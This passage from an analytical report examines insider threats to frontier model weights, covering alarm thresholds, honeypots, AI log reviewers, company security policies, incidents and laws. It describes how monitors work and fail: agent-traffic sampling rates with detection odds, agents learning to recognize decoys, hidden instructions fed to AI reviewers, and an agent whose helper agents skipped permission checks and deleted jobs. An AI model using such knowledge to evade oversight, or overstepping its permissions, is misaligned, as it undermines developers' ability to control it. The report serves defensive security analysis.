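| 4 | 3 or 4 | 95% |
| 5 | fewer than 1 | 73% |

With a threshold of four, the company investigates four or five cases a month instead of 1,000 alarms, one of which probably involves the culprit. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* argues that acting on every signal is costly for a detector's users, while ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes rules for when to wait before responding.

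The table's assumption that false alarms fall on people at random is too optimistic. An interpretability researcher whose experiments always look strange might exceed the threshold every month. Comparing people with others who do similar work would help, as would raising the threshold for those with many more interactions.

Grouping actions fails if the malicious ones appear under different identities. An employee could start five agents and have each take one suspicious action, so the company should also group agents by the person who started them, the project and the underlying model. RAND recommends looking for anomalies across all of a user's sessions, and across all users at a given time. Grouping doesn't help when a single action can do the damage, such as one unauthorized copy of the full weights, so the company has to prevent that action or investigate every alarm.

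Axelsson warns that an attacker may gradually train a detector to treat malicious activity as normal. An insider could do this by downloading slightly more each week. At SL4, RAND wants an alert for any communication that doesn't fit a small set of well-understood uses. That could work for a connection that accepts only job templates, but it would raise alarms constantly on a server where researchers run new experiments every day.

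### Decoy files

RAND's SL3 benchmark includes honeypots, which are fake targets that alert the security team when someone uses them. They cause few false alarms because nobody has an honest reason to touch them. A honeypot could be a fake copy of the weights on a poorly protected server that no employee is supposed to access. Most staff shouldn't know which honeypots exist. In 2024, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* page described plans for honeypots, including fake model weights, for "high precision detection" of unauthorized access.

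RAND notes that many experts consider honeypots ineffective. Their obvious weakness is that an insider who works with the real weights already knows where they are. A careful thief could also test a decoy by running it, since random numbers don't produce sensible text. Backup programs or search tools may set off false alarms by opening the file, although the company can usually exclude them.

Decoys seem more promising against outsiders and insiders who go beyond their usual work. They may be particularly useful for AI agents, which often explore the systems around them and sometimes look for credentials. A fake login token that grants no access but triggers an alarm takes almost no effort to create, so a company could place hundreds of them. However, agents may learn to recognize decoys, so a lack of alarms would be weak evidence that they are behaving well.

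### AI models that read the logs

AI models can read a million records a month, which is too many for people to read. At 2,000 tokens per record and $5 per million tokens, reading them all would cost $10,000 a month. A model can also consider context that a simple detector ignores, such as whether a job's code matches its stated purpose.

Anthropic's roadmap sets a goal of moving toward an "eyes on everything" state by January 1, 2027. The company wants to keep comprehensive, centralized records of its critical AI development activities and have AI analyze them for security threats and concerning behaviour by human and AI insiders. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that the analysis should look for training processes or data that conflict with Claude's constitution, the public document defining how the model should behave. If it works, this could catch attempts to build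 a concealed loyalty into the model.

An AI reviewer could also sort the alarms from a simpler detector. If it dismissed 95% of the false alarms in the example and kept 90% of the true ones, people would have about 50 false alarms and four true ones left to check. The improvement would be smaller if the reviewer tended to make the same mistakes as the detector.

This reviewer would have the same weaknesses as an AI approver, because insiders can hide instructions in what it reads and it may share the faults of the model it watches. A company can reduce these risks by using different models, having people check a random sample of records, and preventing the reviewer from changing the log. The company also has to protect the central record, which would be a valuable target for spies and could threaten staff privacy and whistleblowers.

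It is hard to know whether such a system works when it finds nothing. Anthropic used to check a representative sample of its later-stage training data and rewards against the constitution, but it stopped doing this routinely because the process found nothing that existing reviews had missed. There may have been nothing to find, or the process may have missed it too. The best way to test reviewers is to plant harmful examples and unregistered jobs, then count how many they catch. RAND proposes a similar test at SL4, in which software inside the protected environment continually tries to copy itself out.

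### Deterring, interrupting and investigating

Logging can discourage people from misusing their access, help a company stop misuse in progress, or help it work out afterwards what happened. These three uses have different requirements.

Logs deter people only if they know that the company keeps them and will act on them. The company can still keep the details secret, and for SL4 RAND recommends several monitoring systems that most employees cannot see. Deterrence probably does little against AI agents, or against a spy who expects to leave the country before anyone reads the log.

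To interrupt misuse, the company has to respond before the insider finishes. A thief who copies 100 GB at 1 GB a second needs less than two minutes, so even an excellent daily review would come too late. Output limits can stretch the copying over months or years, which gives reviewers time to act. Automatic blocking is faster than any review, but it is suitable only for checks that raise few false alarms. Stopping every unregistered job would occasionally delay a researcher by an hour. Suspending an account at every alarm from the general detector would lock out honest users about 1,000 times a month.

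The company has more time to respond when an unsanctioned variant stays on the company's machines. If a daily check finds an unregistered adapter, staff can delete it to prevent further use and revoke its creator's access, though they can't take back answers it has already given.

Investigators need old records. Google could trace Linwei Ding's uploads back more than 18 months because it still had the logs. A company that deleted its logs after 90 days would have missed most of them. The basic records take up little storage, since a million 2 KB records a month add only 2 GB.

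If someone steals model weights, investigators can use good records to find out which checkpoint the thief took, whose account they used and whether they took anything else. The company can then block the route the thief used and warn others about what the model can do. But it cannot recall the copy, so investigating a theft is a poor substitute for preventing it when the model is among the most dangerous.

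## What companies commit to, what the law requires and how much is in place

Each company decides how many of these controls to adopt. No American or European law sets how many people may access a model's weights or how many must approve copying them. The most specific promises are in the companies' own safety policies, and Anthropic's have changed considerably since 2025.

### How Anthropic put insiders out of scope

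Anthropic's security requirements depend on what a model can do. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a model that could significantly help someone with a basic science degree make weapons of mass destruction had to meet a security standard called ASL-3. The standard covers criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate spies and "internal employees". Anthropic promises controls against "basic" insiders, but a footnote to the standard excludes "sophisticated" insiders, who matter most for protecting weights.

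The footnote defines "basic" and "sophisticated" insiders by their access, not their skill. A basic insider has no permanent or temporary access to the systems that process weights, while a sophisticated insider has such access or can request it. An engineer who loads the weights every day is therefore sophisticated, even if they have never hacked anything.

Earlier versions had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to Anthropic (2026). The wider exclusion took effect on May 14, 2025, eight days before Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4, its first model released under ASL-3.

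Anthropic gave two reasons, which it repeats in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The first was that the weapons risk came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and a widely shared jailbreak (a way of getting past them) was more likely to cause that than theft by one of a few employees. The second was that the risk from models that automate AI research came mainly from sabotage by the models, which doesn't require anyone to steal weights.

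The first reason holds if a thief hides the weights or sells them to one buyer. It is weaker if the thief posts them online, as somebody did with LLaMA, because a single leak gives everybody a copy without safeguards, and the company can't fix that the way it would fix a jailbreak. The second reason is an odd argument for leaving insiders out, since a model that sabotages its developer from within is itself an insider with access.

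### What version 3 changed

Version 2.2 committed Anthropic to deleting a model's weights if the model needed ASL-3 security and Anthropic couldn't provide it, even with interim measures. Anthropic would also pause the training of any equally capable model. A model that could dramatically speed up AI development would have needed protection against theft by states.

Version 3 replaced this approach on February 24, 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to on its own. Security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" is now one of the recommendations. It applies to, among others, models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at competitive cost or that help double the pace of AI progress.

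The recommendations are much stricter about insiders than version 2.2 was. Under them, even malicious employees with the highest level of access should get no significant help in causing a catastrophe, and developers should account for "the possibility of unauthorized modification of models". The controls should restrict everyone, including the chief executive. Anthropic itself plans to publish regular Risk Reports on its models and to set up the AI-reviewed logs described earlier.

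Anthropic's models could become able to automate the work of top research teams some months before its planned security improvements are in place. Anthropic (2026) thinks its models could plausibly do this work as soon as early 2027. Its target date for hardening its internal systems against theft of weights and tampering with training is July 1, 2027, and it aims to complete only "a strong majority" of the improvements on its list by then.

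Anthropic makes two firmer promises about such models, but both depend on its competitors. If it clearly leads, it will delay development until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk. If every competitor near that level has strong safety measures, it will delay until its own measures match theirs. Neither promise applies when a close competitor has weak security, which may well be the most likely case.

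In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator thezvi argues that the new policy leaves almost no meaningful commitments about releases, because Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then judges that argument itself. This criticism seems fair for security against states, where a requirement became a recommendation. It is less fair for insiders with access to weights, because version 2.2 had already excluded them and left little for version 3 to remove.

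### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires security controls for models with "High" capability. For "Critical" capability, it requires safeguards during development as well as at release. The controls include giving people the least access they need, monitoring, and independent security audits. OpenAI doesn't divide insiders into groups as Anthropic does, so it doesn't exclude any group, but it also hasn't promised to protect against any particular kind of insider.

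The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's security levels (SLs). It recommends SL2 for models that could give substantial help with cyberattacks or mass-casualty weapons, SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. RAND's SL2 doesn't cover insiders, so Google could follow this recommendation for a model that could help with cyberattacks and still have little protection against an employee who wanted to steal it.

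| Company | Employees who can reach weights | AI agents | Effect of rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Outside the ASL-3 standard; covered by industry recommendations | Monitoring, with findings in Risk Reports | No firm promise above ASL-3 unless rivals are behind or equally careful |
| OpenAI | General access controls | Automated monitoring of the strongest models when they use tools | May adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards |
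| Google DeepMind | SL3 or above only for models that speed up AI research | Safety review of large internal deployments | Presents its security levels as the minimum for the whole field |

None of these policies specifies how many people may use the weights or rules out ever giving an AI agent permission to fine-tune a frontier model. OpenAI introduced its rule on monitoring agents after the attack on Hugging Face, and the rule is separate from the framework.

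### Staff in other companies' data centres

Anthropic runs its models largely on servers owned by cloud companies, whose staff can physically access them. The 2025 policy is unclear about whether its security standard has to protect against those staff. A technician who can open a server arguably has access to a system that processes weights, which would make the technician a sophisticated insider and therefore out of scope. But the policy also lists corporate espionage teams as in scope, and it requires Anthropic to document how it will meet the standard on a partner's machines.

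Critics argued that data-centre staff do count and that Anthropic was therefore probably breaking its own policy. They said that weights can be no safer than the company that hosts them, and that Anthropic was unlikely to withstand a determined espionage team inside a cloud provider.

An Anthropic employee replied that they also considered such people in scope if those people had physical access to the machines but no authorized access to the weights. The employee had the impression that Anthropic was highly protected against them and broadly meeting its standard, but added that this wasn't their decision and that they didn't know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls. The employee also said Anthropic would still treat theft by someone out of scope as a security incident.

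So both sides agreed on who should count but disagreed on how well the weights were protected. The public evidence gives the critics some support but doesn't settle the disagreement. In October 2026 Anthropic added data-centre physical security to its list of improvements because it was building more data centres of its own. Its prototype of an extremely secure research environment paid little attention to physical controls, according to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026).

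### What Anthropic has in place

Anthropic gave the fullest public account of its security in a 186-page Risk Report on August 14, 2026. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) lists ten controls on the weights. Two people must approve access, staff must use hardware keys and authorized devices, and privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour. Other controls limit outgoing data, divide the network, restrict where weights may be stored in the cloud, and allow only approved software to run. Anthropic also monitors activity centrally and rejects privileged operations from unapproved locations.

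This is a good list that includes most of the kinds of control recommended in the earlier sections. But the public report omits caveats on six of the ten controls and doesn't identify which six, so an outsider can't tell, for example, whether the two-person rule has an exception for automated jobs.

The report still excludes sophisticated insiders, along with states that use previously unknown attacks. Anthropic says no frontier developer can yet defend against them. It expects the problem to get harder because it is adding computers from providers whose security varies, and its models are improving faster than its defences. Stealing the weights also becomes relatively more attractive as Anthropic closes off legitimate ways to get unrestricted answers from a model.

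Anthropic has been reducing access since April, when its security team began a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that fewer people and automated accounts now have standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. Computing clusters block all outgoing traffic by default, and internal services have to verify each other's identity. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams paused most new features. Anthropic doesn't say how many people or automated accounts still have standing access, so outsiders can't compare the number with RAND's limits of 100, 50 and 20 people.

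Monitoring of AI agents was patchier. As of mid-July, ai.rud.is gives these rates for the automated monitors that review internal traffic after the fact:

| Internal traffic | Share reviewed |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answers from common agent software | All |
| Other reasoning and answers that involve tools | 5% |
| High-impact tool use by common coding agents | 25% |
| Other traffic that involves tools | 0.2% |
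| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently |

If a monitor randomly sampled 0.2% of requests, it would have about an 18% chance of seeing at least one of 100 suspicious requests made by an agent. At a 25% rate, it would have a 94% chance of seeing at least one of ten. According to ai.rud.is, the hacking incidents behind Anthropic's higher estimate of misalignment risk all occurred in the traffic sampled at 0.2%.

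A second stage filters out false alarms and sends about 50 cases a week to researchers. Anthropic concedes that there are simple ways to disable the monitoring and describes them only in the unredacted report. By the end of August, it had extended the monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents and had begun building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

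### Three failures of access control

The longest gap in the August report lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. During this time, Anthropic's classifiers, separate models that block dangerous biological answers, didn't run on any traffic from the platforms where outside workers rate and write conversations. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that roughly 50,000 people had access to these platforms and held about 133 million exchanges. Vendors had vetted these workers, often with checks too weak to stop even an unsophisticated attacker.

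A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody received a record of the answers the classifiers would have flagged. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the workers had typed. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62 and found no clear misuse, although a few could have had harmful uses.

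Contractors at data-labelling vendors caused the second failure, which is probably the incident that news reports described in April. They exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, which let them use models outside their assigned work for several weeks. For about two of those weeks the models included Mythos Preview, without its biological classifiers. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip, cut off access within 90 minutes and fixed the flaw the same day. Nobody took weights or customer data.

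In the third case, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start helper agents that skipped permission checks, and one helper deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic wasn't monitoring the employee's use of AI or the helpers, and noticed only because of the damage. It thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but can't confirm this without monitoring records. New controls would very likely block the same mistake, but monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of such clusters.

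The third failure did little harm, but it is the most worrying one for unsanctioned variants because the agent could evidently run jobs on a sensitive cluster without checks. If one of those jobs had fine-tuned a model, nothing would have broken and Anthropic might never have noticed.

The classifier gap also shows how incomplete a company's own list of risks can be. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February while the gap was open, did not list the platforms as a risk. Anthropic has since raised its assessment of the biological risk at that time from very low to low. It also now thinks it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) agreed that this was the right thing to worry about and added that such mistakes often last a long time and affect a great deal of use. Even so, thezvi considered the report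 a moderately good sign overall. That seems right, since companies that publish less may have had similar failures.

### What outsiders report

The Financial Times reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, which roughly fits what Anthropic has published. SL3 is the first level meant to withstand insiders, so a company can hardly claim to have fully reached it if it excludes insiders with access to weights from the threats it commits to defend against. The difference between "at" and "just below" matters here because a company just below SL3 could have every SL3 defence against criminal gangs and still lack the ones against its own staff.

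The evidence about OpenAI comes more from its employees. Reuters reported in November 2026 that some had warned for years about security lapses, including the shared code repository. OpenAI replied that the repository holds no weights, but this is only partly reassuring because the reply leaves out how many employees can start a fine-tuning job.

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The delay is evidence that Anthropic takes its security gaps seriously and that its leaders did not think its security was ready for the next model.

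### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to addressing unsanctioned model variants. It applies in full to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with over 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorized modification or transfer "by internal or external parties". An employee who secretly fine-tunes an unreleased model is making such a modification.

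SB 53 doesn't set a minimum standard for security. A developer has to describe its approach, follow that description and avoid materially false statements about it. A company that honestly described weak controls and applied them would probably comply. These duties may not cover a developer's voluntary policy. Anthropic says it addresses requirements such as SB 53's in separate compliance frameworks, so breaking a commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy would not automatically break the law.

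The reporting duty is narrow too. Developers must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Unauthorized access to model weights, or their modification or theft, counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so this part of the law does not require a company to report a theft that causes neither. Developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, which could cover AI agents.

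New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. As amended, it closely resembles SB 53, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

The European Union's AI Act sets a more substantive duty, requiring providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act doesn't define "adequate", so the details are in the Code of Practice. Signing the Code is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognized way to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it.

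The Code asks signatories to name the attackers they intend to withstand, who must include insiders. Its measures include background checks on anyone who might get read or write access to unreleased weights, training in recognizing insider threats, sandboxes around models, and checks for tampering with training data. Signatories should review who has access at least every six months and harden the interfaces to the weights, for instance by limiting output. They may use other measures that achieve the same result. They should also report serious security breaches within five days, whether or not anyone is hurt, including any in which a model copies out its own weights.

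| Law | Duty on the security of weights | Maximum penalty | Penalties apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Publish a framework and follow it | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Publish a framework and follow it | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |
| AI Act (EU) | Ensure adequate cybersecurity | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2026 |

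A fine of $1 million is tiny for a frontier developer, so the American laws will probably work mainly through publicity. The European penalty could be large enough to change a company's budget. However, the Act covers models placed on the European market, and it is less clear how far it applies to models that only a company's own staff use. Such models are often the strongest, and the ones an insider would most want to alter. Anthropic's August report describes one, Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and which the company has no plans to release.

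### Whether companies can afford strong security

Anthropic argues for its new policy on the grounds that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the field. OpenAI's and Google's policies also make allowances for what rivals do.

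This competitive argument is decent when applied to pausing but weaker when applied to protecting weights. A company that spends heavily to make its products refuse dangerous requests bears the cost while everybody shares the benefit. A company that protects its weights keeps most of the benefit, because a theft could hand its lead to the rivals it is worried about. The argument is stronger for secret fine-tuning or misuse inside the company, where the victims may be outsiders and the company loses less.

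The burden of the strictest measures is still unknown. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much they would slow its work, and it planned to soon deploy systems for running models in isolated environments. It has not published the measurements, and until somebody does, the claim that such security is too burdensome is largely a guess.

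Companies can clearly take less disruptive measures and keep releasing models. Anthropic reassigned 150 engineers and paused most new features, but it still released a new flagship model in June, and most teams had met the conditions for returning to their normal work by early summer. Its training delay is a larger sacrifice, and would be easier to repeat if rivals had to do the same. Anthropic now says the world would benefit from a lawful and verifiable way for the whole industry to coordinate its pace. That is a good reason to want binding rules, but it doesn't justify leaving old permissions in place, because removing them hardly slows a company down.

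### Who can check compliance

Most of the checking happens inside the companies. At Anthropic, at least 200 employees can read the unredacted Risk Report, and staff can report violations anonymously, including to an executive who doesn't answer to the officer in charge of the policy. SB 53 also legally protects employees who work on catastrophic risk and report dangers. This may be the most useful check on access to weights, since these employees can see whether colleagues follow the two-person rule.

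Anthropic also commissions an outside review about once a year, but the review checks only whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its security works. It must obtain a full outside review of a Risk Report only if a model has crossed its threshold for automated AI research and the public version of the report omits information that matters to the risk. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to be independent of the company's investors, can demand a review at any time, but had not done so as of August, according to The Next Web.

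Anthropic asked Mythos 5 to review the August report and gave it access to internal messages, documents and code. In 24 minutes, Mythos 5 produced several criticisms, which Anthropic published and called fair. One was that Anthropic had fully redacted an incident from which readers could have learned a lot about how its models behave. The review was useful, but it wasn't independent because Mythos 5 is one of the models being assessed.

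Outside experts have found problems when companies gave them access. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring of its agents and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) raised no objection to how Anthropic presented its evidence in February, but found that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Anthropic has since promised to embed independent evaluators in the company, with deeper access than outside testers usually get. It planned to publish a proposal by December 15, 2026, on how governments could support this.

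Regulators differ mainly in what they can demand from companies. California's attorney general can sue a developer that breaks SB 53, but the law requires no outside audit, so the state depends heavily on published documents, incident reports and whistleblowers. The European Commission's AI Office can require companies to provide information and can evaluate models itself. For instance, it could ask for a list of the people and automated accounts with standing access to the weights and compare it with what the company promised.
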